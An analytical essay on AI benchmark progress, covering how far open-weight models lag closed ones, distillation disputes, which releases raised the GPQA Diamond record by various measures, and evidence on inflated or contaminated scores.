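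In October 2025, Epoch AI measured how long open models took to catch up with the best closed models on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. It counted an open model as having caught up if its score was not significantly lower. By this rule, DeepSeek-V2, with 125 points, matched GPT-4, with 126, after about 14 months.

From January 2023 to October 2025, open-weight models lagged closed models by an average of 3.5 months, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap in scores was 7 index points, about the difference between o3 and GPT-5. The gap closed completely at times, such as before OpenAI released o1-mini, when Llama 3.1 405B was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the index.

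Epoch AI repeated the study in May 2026 and found that open models had lagged by an average of four months, or 8 index points, since January. For each day, the researchers identified the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open model. To test this, they recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores and required the open model to score higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations.

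That is a generous definition of catching up. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

Epoch AI also thinks its estimate may be too low for other reasons. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise public scores. Closed developers may also have better unreleased models.

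*How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis by the people who run the coding benchmark WeirdML, measured this difference on 17 benchmarks using a method much like the lag table's. For each benchmark, it set a series of score levels, usually five points apart, and calculated the time between the first closed model and the first open model to reach each one. Open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks, including Diamond, and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

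Developers of open models may be training towards public tests or failing to remove test questions from their training data. Faulty set-ups at hosting companies may also lower scores on private tests, because testers often run open models through outside hosts to keep the developers from seeing the questions.

The analysis also found that the lag was shortest around R1's release in January 2025 and has grown since. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They divided the history of language models into three eras and measured how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. In the reasoning era, R1-0528 did so after 8.5 months. In the present era of agents, Kimi K2.6 matched Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. They concluded that the time halves with each era.

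Diamond scores help explain the disagreement. R1 passed the 70 percent mark 4.3 months after o1-preview did, but it did not match o1-preview's score of 73.3 percent. R1-0528 was the first open model in the table above to match it, 8.5 months after o1-preview. The lag is therefore twice as long if R1 doesn't count as catching up. Cloutier and colleagues also have only three eras to compare, and their trend depends on which model they choose to start each one. GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2, which had scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their tests.

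yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses a third measure, Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. It calculates a lag of 9.8 months for DeepSeek-V3, which had about the same index score as Claude 3 Opus, and 3.4 months for GLM-5.2. On Diamond, DeepSeek-V3 scored well above Opus and almost the same as the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so its lag was only about six months.

Newer results for particular skills show longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study that found open models six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, with GLM-5.3 the best of them. Another study, from September, found them about seven months behind on questions about assembling IKEA furniture from photographs. Diamond is public, text-only and almost saturated by top models, so it probably makes open models look closer to closed ones than they are on many other tasks.

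### From Meta to Chinese developers

In mid-2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was the best open-weight model on Diamond. It was eight points ahead of DeepSeek-Coder-V2, which scored 43 percent and was the best Chinese open model Epoch AI had tested by then. That July, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay titled "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward".

Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview overtook Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in November 2024, and Chinese developers have had the highest open-weight scores in the first table since then. DeepSeek's R1 scored 20 points higher than Llama 3.1 405B with about a tenth of the training computation, by Epoch AI's estimates. Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released in April 2025, scored slightly below R1. That was a respectable result for a model that answers without a long chain of thought, but Meta had no open reasoning model to compete with R1.

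Chinese companies had turned to open weights well before R1. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues) traces the shift to late 2022, when the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China and, a month later, OpenAI released ChatGPT. R1's success then led more companies to do the same. The Chinese search company Baidu, which had defended closed models, released its ERNIE 4.5 model openly and cited DeepSeek as a reason.

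Meta moved the other way in April 2026, when it released Muse Spark, its first fully closed model. City News Service's *China's AI Labs Are Betting the Future Is Open* (2026) reports that Meta's concerns included other laboratories using Llama's architecture without permission. Meta has said it plans to offer open versions of its new models eventually.

The division between the two countries has exceptions. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b two days before GPT-5, and Alibaba offers some of its stronger Qwen models only as a service. In October 2026 the American companies Nvidia and Reflection released new open models for businesses, after a year in which Chinese laboratories had mostly led, according to PYMNTS.

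The lag between Chinese and American models differs from the lag between open and closed models, because the best open models were often American until late 2024. Epoch AI found that Chinese models, open and closed, had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

Diamond has become less useful for following the competition among open models. *"Better than DeepSeek"* (Franzen, 2026) reports that MiMo-V2.6-Pro, from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, led the open models on Artificial Analysis' index in September. It scored 46 points, ahead of Grok 4.6 with 44 and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 41. Both of those closed models score above 94 percent on Diamond, which leaves little room to beat them there.

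Some open developers have also changed their priorities. Amin compared each model's Diamond score with the score expected from its results on SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair test. Over four releases, DeepSeek's models went from 11 points above the expected score to 5 points below it, which suggests that the company was giving coding higher priority.

### How much of the catching up is distillation?

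American companies say that Chinese developers caught up partly by distillation, training their models on the output of American ones. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of campaigns to "illicitly extract Claude's capabilities to improve their own models". WTOP News' *Chinese AI model takes US tech industry by surprise* (2026) reports that OpenAI has made similar accusations and that the Chinese government calls the claim "groundless".

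Anthropic accepts that distillation can be legitimate, but complains that competitors can use it to gain abilities at a fraction of the time and cost of developing them independently. American companies also build on Chinese models. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, has acknowledged basing one of its main products on Kimi K2.5.

Much of the evidence that distillation matters concerns computation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computation in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. The smaller companies still stayed within months of the leaders, so something must have helped them keep up. Distillation is known to work, since Qwen models trained on R1's answers reached a given Diamond score with several times less pretraining computation than ordinary models needed.

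DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to distill R1 into smaller models. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, about 25 times as many.

But distillation helps less on Diamond than on some other tests. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the same Qwen models cut computation by several orders of magnitude, far more than on Diamond, probably because Diamond depends more on stored facts.

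R1-Zero is the best evidence against distillation as the main cause, because it scored almost 17 points higher than DeepSeek-V3 without training on any worked examples of reasoning. OpenAI also hid o1's reasoning, so DeepSeek could not simply have trained on it. However, the base model's training text included some answers from OpenAI's models.

Chinese developers can also cite their own engineering. Moonshot AI says that changes to the architecture and training of Kimi K3 made it about 2.5 times as compute-efficient as Kimi K2. The company has published the weights and a technical report, so outsiders can examine much of the design, but not necessarily where the training data came from.

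Ideas also spread without anyone copying a model's output. After OpenAI showed with o1 that reasoning models worked, several laboratories built their own within months. Epoch AI doubts that this gives smaller companies much of an advantage, because the leaders can borrow ideas too, particularly from developers who publish their methods.

Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation makes up for only part of a tenfold disadvantage in computation. Distillation is more useful for catching up with the best existing models than for overtaking them. A company that wants its models to reason well in many situations probably still has to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an investor's analysis, also rejects distillation as a full explanation, but argues that it shortens the expensive last stage of turning a strong base model into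 a leading one.

The open models' weaker results on private benchmarks are consistent with some of their progress being narrow. Distillation is not the only possible cause, because a developer can train towards public tests without using anyone else's model. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, presumes that the leading Chinese laboratories focus slightly more on benchmarks than their American rivals because they want to appear close behind. It also calls the Chinese models "genuinely strong" and rejects the view that they owe their standing to overfitting.

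Only the developers could test this directly, by training the same model with and without the disputed data and comparing the scores. On the public evidence, distillation has probably shortened open models' lag on Diamond since 2025, but R1-Zero shows that an open developer could achieve the largest single improvement, from reasoning training, mostly by its own work.

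## Which releases raised the record most, and whether the gains are real

The largest single rise in the GPQA Diamond record between GPT-4 and GPT-5 came from either Claude 3 Opus or OpenAI's first reasoning models, depending on what counts as a record.

In the table below, the announced record is the highest score anyone had announced, including scores for unreleased models and scores from a vote among many answers. The public record includes only models that customers could use, giving one answer per question with no worked examples in the prompt. It excludes premium modes such as o1 pro and GPT-5 pro, which use extra computation on each question. Both records start with GPT-4, which scored 35.7 percent with no worked examples (the public record) and 38.8 percent with five (the announced record).

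| Release | Public record | Gain in points | Announced record | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | 73.3% | 13.9 | 78.3% (with o1) | 11.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | 50.4% | 7.9 | 59.5% | 20.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | 42.5% | 6.8 | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 59.4% | 5.8 | 67.2% | 7.7 |
| o3-mini, January 2025 | 79.7% | 4.0 | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 84.0% | 3.8 | | |
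| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 53.6% | 3.2 | | |
| o1, December 2024 | 75.7% | 2.4 | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, upgraded, June 2025 | 86.4% | 2.4 | | |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 87.5% | 1.1 | | |
| Grok 3 (Think), February 2025 | 80.2% | 0.5 | | |
| o3 preview, December 2024 | not released | | 87.7% | 9.4 |
| GPT-5 pro, August 2025 | premium mode | | 88.4% | 0.7 |

Claude 3 Opus raised the announced record by far the most, but its gain is overstated. Anthropic published a score based on a vote among 32 answers, while GPT-4 had only single-answer scores.

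In public results, o1-preview raised the record most if GPT-4 Turbo is counted, scoring 13.9 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If Turbo is left out, Claude 3 Opus made the largest gain, at 14.7 points over the original GPT-4. Opus led the later, April version of Turbo by only one or two points.

Second place is just as uncertain, because GPT-4o set a record only when tested with its ChatGPT system prompt. If that record is excluded, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gain is 9.0 points, which moves it ahead of Opus.

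A compromise would be to count only single-answer scores but include unreleased models. Under that rule, the o1 that OpenAI announced in September 2024 has the largest gain, 17.9 points over Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

GPT-5 itself set no record under either rule, and GPT-5 pro's small gain disappears if xAI's Grok 4 Heavy had already scored as high.

Seven of the eleven gains on the public record amount to eight questions or fewer, so ranking them by size means little. If the two scores in each comparison are treated as independent, the gain for o1-preview is about three standard errors, and the gain for Claude 3 Opus over GPT-4 Turbo is about 1.6.

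### Points, odds and errors

Ranking by percentage points treats a rise from 50 to 55 percent as equal to a rise from 90 to 95. Three other measures treat them differently, and o1-preview's rise from 59.4 to 73.3 percent illustrates each.

The first is the correction for guessing that Epoch AI used in its price estimates. If p is the score as a fraction, the corrected score is

$$k=\frac{p-0.25}{0.75}$$

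This gives 45.9 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 64.4 percent for o1-preview, a gain of 18.5 points. The formula assumes that a model either solves a question or guesses at random among all four options. A model that rules out two options and guesses between the others would be right half the time, and the formula would count it as solving a third of the questions.

The correction multiplies every gain by four-thirds, so it can't change the ranking of the gains, but it does change the ratios between scores. Grok 4's uncorrected score was about two and a half times GPT-4's. After the correction, the scores are 83.3 and 14.3 percent, which makes Grok 4's nearly six times as high.

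Log-odds compare right answers with wrong ones:

$$\text{log-odds}=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.46 right answers for each wrong one, and o1-preview gave 2.75. The natural logarithms of these ratios, called log-odds, are 0.38 and 1.01, a gain of 0.63. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses log-odds to compare scores on two mathematics tests. It assumes that both scores follow an S-shaped curve as training computation increases, so plotting one test's log-odds against the other's gives roughly a straight line.

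Log-odds measure ability only approximately on Diamond, because its questions vary in difficulty and guessing alone earns 25 percent rather than 0.

The last measure is the share of remaining errors that a release removed. For a rise from $p_1$ to $p_2$, it is

$$\frac{p_2-p_1}{1-p_1}$$

Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed about 80 questions and o1-preview about 53, so o1-preview removed 34 percent of the errors. Cutting 80 errors to 40 counts the same on this measure as cutting 10 to 5. The measure also assumes that a model could remove every error, but faulty answer keys prevent that. Correcting for guessing doesn't change the percentage, because it multiplies both error counts by the same factor.

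| Release | Gain corrected for guessing | Gain in log-odds | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 18.5 points | 0.63 | 34.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10.5 points | 0.32 | 13.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 9.1 points | 0.29 | 10.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.7 points | 0.24 | 12.5% |
| o3-mini | 5.3 points | 0.23 | 16.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March | 5.1 points | 0.26 | 19.2% |
| GPT-4o | 4.3 points | 0.13 | 6.5% |
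| o1, December | 3.2 points | 0.13 | 9.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, June | 3.2 points | 0.19 | 15.0% |
| Grok 4 | 1.5 points | 0.10 | 8.1% |
| Grok 3 (Think) | 0.7 points | 0.03 | 2.5% |

On the public record, o1-preview ranks first by every measure. Later releases place higher when ranked by errors removed. With that measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro's March version moves from sixth to second, and Claude 3 Opus drops from second to fifth.

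Combining log-odds with the guessing correction favours early releases instead, because GPT-4 scored so close to the guessing level. On this measure, GPT-4 Turbo gains 0.60, more than Opus (0.52) and not far behind o1-preview (0.76).

Which release raised the announced record most also depends on the measure. The o3 preview removed 43 percent of the errors that remained after the o1 announcement, compared with 34 percent each for Opus and o1. By log-odds, Opus still leads with a gain of 0.84, followed by the o3 preview with 0.68 and o1 with 0.57.

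### GPT-4 to GPT-5 in one step

Epoch AI compared the advance from GPT-4 to GPT-5 with that from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and found dramatic improvements both times. It had to use different tests for the two steps because most tests on which GPT-3 scored well enough to be informative were saturated before GPT-5 came out. For each step, it chose tests that were widely cited at the time, particularly ones on which the older model struggled. These tests left plenty of room for large gains, so the comparison can't easily show that progress slowed.

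GPQA Diamond was one of the tests for the second step. Epoch AI could not find a Diamond score for the first GPT-4, from March 2023, so it used the June 2023 version, gpt-4-0613. It used the same version for MATH Level 5, but the earliest available score on a mock AIME exam came from the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, a much improved model.

Epoch AI describes the gains as a loose lower bound. This assumes that the March 2023 model was no better than its successors, which is likely, but updates don't always raise scores. OpenAI's November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored seven points lower on Diamond than the August version.

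The published Diamond scores rose 50 points, from 35.7 percent for GPT-4 to 85.7 percent for GPT-5, which cut the error rate by 78 percent. Epoch AI's own runs of the two models show a gain of 51 or 52 points. Epoch AI acknowledges that raw points are an imperfect measure, since the last few points on a test may be harder to gain than those in the middle.

Most of the 50-point gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 came from models released between them. Among OpenAI's models, o1-preview scored 19.7 points higher than GPT-4o, while GPT-5 scored only 2.4 points higher than o3, so a regular user of o3 would have seen little difference on questions like these after switching to GPT-5.

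Epoch AI compares GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5 using time horizons calculated by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. GPT-4's was 36 times as long as GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times as long as GPT-4's. Epoch AI considers both increases consistent with the long-term trend.

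### Do outside tests confirm the scores?

Most of the scores in the ranking come from the companies that made the models. Epoch AI checked eight published scores against its own runs, choosing the best model it had tested from each developer.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference in points | Epoch AI's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 2.8 |
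| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 2.7 |

Six of the published scores are higher than Epoch AI's. To test whether chance could explain the differences, Epoch AI divided each one by its standard error. A result above 1.96 or below -1.96 would have been significant at the 5 percent level, but all of them were between -1 and 1. Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare.

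A non-significant result is weak evidence that a score isn't inflated, because the test would usually miss inflation of a realistic size. If a developer's method truly added 3 points to a score with a standard error of 2.2 points, as for GPT-5, the result would be significant only about 28 percent of the time under the test's assumptions.

The test is also less sensitive than it could be. Epoch AI and the developers used the same 198 questions, which makes the difference between their scores more precise, but the test doesn't account for this. A gap of two or three points could therefore be meaningful without reaching statistical significance.

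Developers probably report slightly higher scores than an outsider would get. Six of the eight published scores are above Epoch AI's. If each score were equally likely to be above or below, at least six would be above 14 percent of the time. Mistral's score came from an outside evaluator. Without it, six of seven are above, which would happen by chance about 6 percent of the time, and the average difference is 1.1 points. The developers' choice of prompts and settings could explain a gap of that size.

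Testing one model per developer also leaves out larger gaps, such as the seven points for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024.

Rebuilding the ranking from Epoch AI's measurements alone is a better check. Epoch AI measured 33 percent for GPT-4 and 87 percent for Grok 4, a rise of 54 points. The published scores for the same two models differ by 51.8 points, so self-reporting has not exaggerated the overall gain.

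The largest gain still came with reasoning models, when o1 scored 19 points above the best earlier models from Anthropic and Google. The next largest was GPT-4 Turbo's gain of 10 points, twice that of Claude 3 Opus.

### The 74.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.1

One of the eight published scores appears to be for the wrong model. Epoch AI lists 74.9 percent as Anthropic's score for Claude Opus 4.1, but Kellogg (2025) reproduces a table of Anthropic's results that gives 80.9 percent.

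Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025) states that the company obtained the Diamond score using extended thinking of up to 64,000 tokens. The 74.9 percent listed for Opus 4.1 is most likely Claude Opus 4's score without extended thinking, entered by mistake.

Epoch AI's result for Opus 4.1 was 73.2 percent, about what the model would score without extended thinking. That is 7.7 points, or 2.4 standard errors, below Anthropic's 80.9 percent, which would have been the only significant difference among the eight. It would not have been evidence of inflation, because the two runs probably used different settings. This kind of test can't distinguish an exaggerated score from an honest one that a company obtained in a different way.

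### How much can leaked questions add?

Outside tests use the same public questions as the developers' own tests, so they can't rule out contamination. If a model's training data included the questions, its score will be too high no matter who runs the test.

Researchers have found two clear cases, both in 2026 and neither in a model that set a record. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) describes the one involving reworded Diamond questions. The consortium published its training data with the model in July, and members of the public noticed that the data contained rephrased GPQA questions in English and machine-translated German. The consortium confirmed the finding and documented it in a new version of its technical report.

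The cause was a misleading label. The consortium had meant to include rephrased questions from only the training portions of 25 standard tests. GPQA has no training portion, but Hugging Face, which hosts it, labels the whole test "train" by default, and the consortium's software selected data by that label.

During training, the model's Diamond score rose from 32.3 to 43.4 percent, a gain of 22 correct answers. The rise was gradual and similar to the model's gains on other tests, so nobody suspected a leak. The consortium has since removed GPQA from its results and now checks its training data against all its test questions.

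Soofi S would have answered some of those 22 questions correctly through ordinary learning. A comparison with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture, gives a rough idea of how many. Soofi S originally scored 9.6 points higher on Diamond, though other differences in their training data may explain part of that gap.

The second case involves exact copies. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave four open base models five solved examples followed by a test question, and let them keep writing after they had answered it. They counted a test question as leaked only if a model wrote it out in full, with all its options and the correct answer, and none of that text was in the prompt.

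Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 155 of the 448 questions in GPQA's Main set (34.6 percent) in this way. Diamond is part of Main, but Qin and colleagues do not give a separate figure for it. They found no complete GPQA questions in the output of the other three models, from DeepSeek, Tencent and Xiaomi, but note that this does not prove the training data was free of GPQA questions.

The Baidu model scored 59.2 percent on Main, or 32.8 percent if every leaked question is counted as wrong. That adjustment overstates the leak's effect, since the model would have answered some of those questions correctly anyway. The two scores imply that it correctly answered 118 of the 155 leaked questions (76 percent) and 147 of the other 293 (50 percent).

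The other three base models scored between 47.5 and 50.9 percent on the full set. So Baidu's model did about as well as the others on the questions it had not visibly memorised, and the leak raised its overall score by roughly nine points.

If these estimates are about right, contamination can add nine or ten points to the score of a model in the middle of the scale. That is more than any release except o1-preview raised the public record. Closed developers do not publish their training data, so outsiders could not have discovered a mistake like the German consortium's in any of the models that set records.

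### Evidence on the record-setting models

Statistical tests can sometimes detect leaks without access to the training data. Zhang and colleagues looked for one in the 2025 AIME, using scores on an older mathematics test, MATH-500, to predict how well each model should do:

$$\text{logit}(y)=\alpha+\beta\,\text{logit}(m)+\gamma R+\varepsilon$$

Here logit means log-odds, y is the model's AIME score, m is its MATH-500 score, and ε is random error. R is 1 for models released after the February 2025 exam and 0 for earlier ones. If newer models had trained on the exam's problems, they would do better on it than their MATH-500 scores predict, and γ would be positive. With 90 models, the estimate of γ was positive but not significant (p = 0.15), so modest contamination remains possible.

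The result does not show whether GPQA leaked, and the same method would be hard to apply to Diamond because it requires many models from before the questions became public in November 2023. Few capable models existed then, and most of them scored not far above chance.

Zhang and colleagues have some indirect evidence on whether GPQA questions leaked into training data. For a given amount of training computation, they estimated the score that 98 percent of open-weight models stay below, then checked whether the same share of the next group of models stayed below it. For GPQA, the share was within two percentage points of 98 percent in each period up to March 2025. If leaks had become much more common, more of the newer models should have exceeded the old limit. This check would not detect leaks that were equally common throughout.

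Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkBench*, tested some of the relevant models directly by altering the questions. They used language models to move each Diamond question into a new scenario, rephrase some options and shuffle their order. They also made three disrupted versions of the original, one with typing errors and two with irrelevant text added. This gave 792 altered questions. A model's altered score for a question is

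$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\min(A_1,A_2,A_3)+S\right)$$

where $A_1$ to $A_3$ are its results on the disrupted versions and S is its result on the new scenario, each 1 if right and 0 if wrong.

| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.5% | 44.7% | 4.8 |
| o1-preview | 68.4% | 63.8% | 4.6 |
| o3-mini | 72.7% | 71.0% | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58.1% | 53.0% | 5.1 |
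| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.7% | 68.2% | 6.5 |

Huang and colleagues attribute such drops to models having seen the original questions. But the scoring rule lowers scores even without memorisation, because a model earns half the credit only if it gets all three disrupted versions right. A model with an independent 80 percent chance on every version would get all three right 51 percent of the time, and its expected altered score would be 66 percent.

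Some altered questions may also be faulty. The researchers had people check the altered AIME problems but not the science questions, and a typing error in a chemical name can turn one compound into another.

The differences between models are more informative, since the same rule applied to every model. On the original questions, o1-preview scored 18.9 points higher than GPT-4o, and on the altered ones 19.1 points higher. If o1-preview had gained its lead by memorising the wording, altering the questions should have reduced that lead. The lead of o3-mini over o1-preview grew from 4.3 to 7.2 points, though each result comes from a single run.

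Rewording the questions can't rule out every kind of leak, because a model that had learned the solution to a question, perhaps from a paraphrase like those in the German training data, might still recognise the problem in a new scenario.

The subject scores are separate evidence that a leak was not the main cause of o1-preview's gain. Compared with GPT-4o, o1-preview made 74 percent fewer errors in physics but only 33 percent fewer in chemistry. The questions for both subjects are in the same public file, so training on it should have improved both scores by similar amounts. Better reasoning would explain the difference more easily, since physics questions depend more on long calculations.

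There is less evidence that the gains after o3-mini are real. Huang and colleagues did not test Grok 3, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Grok 4, each of which raised the public record by fewer than four points. Eight leaked questions could produce the largest of those gains.
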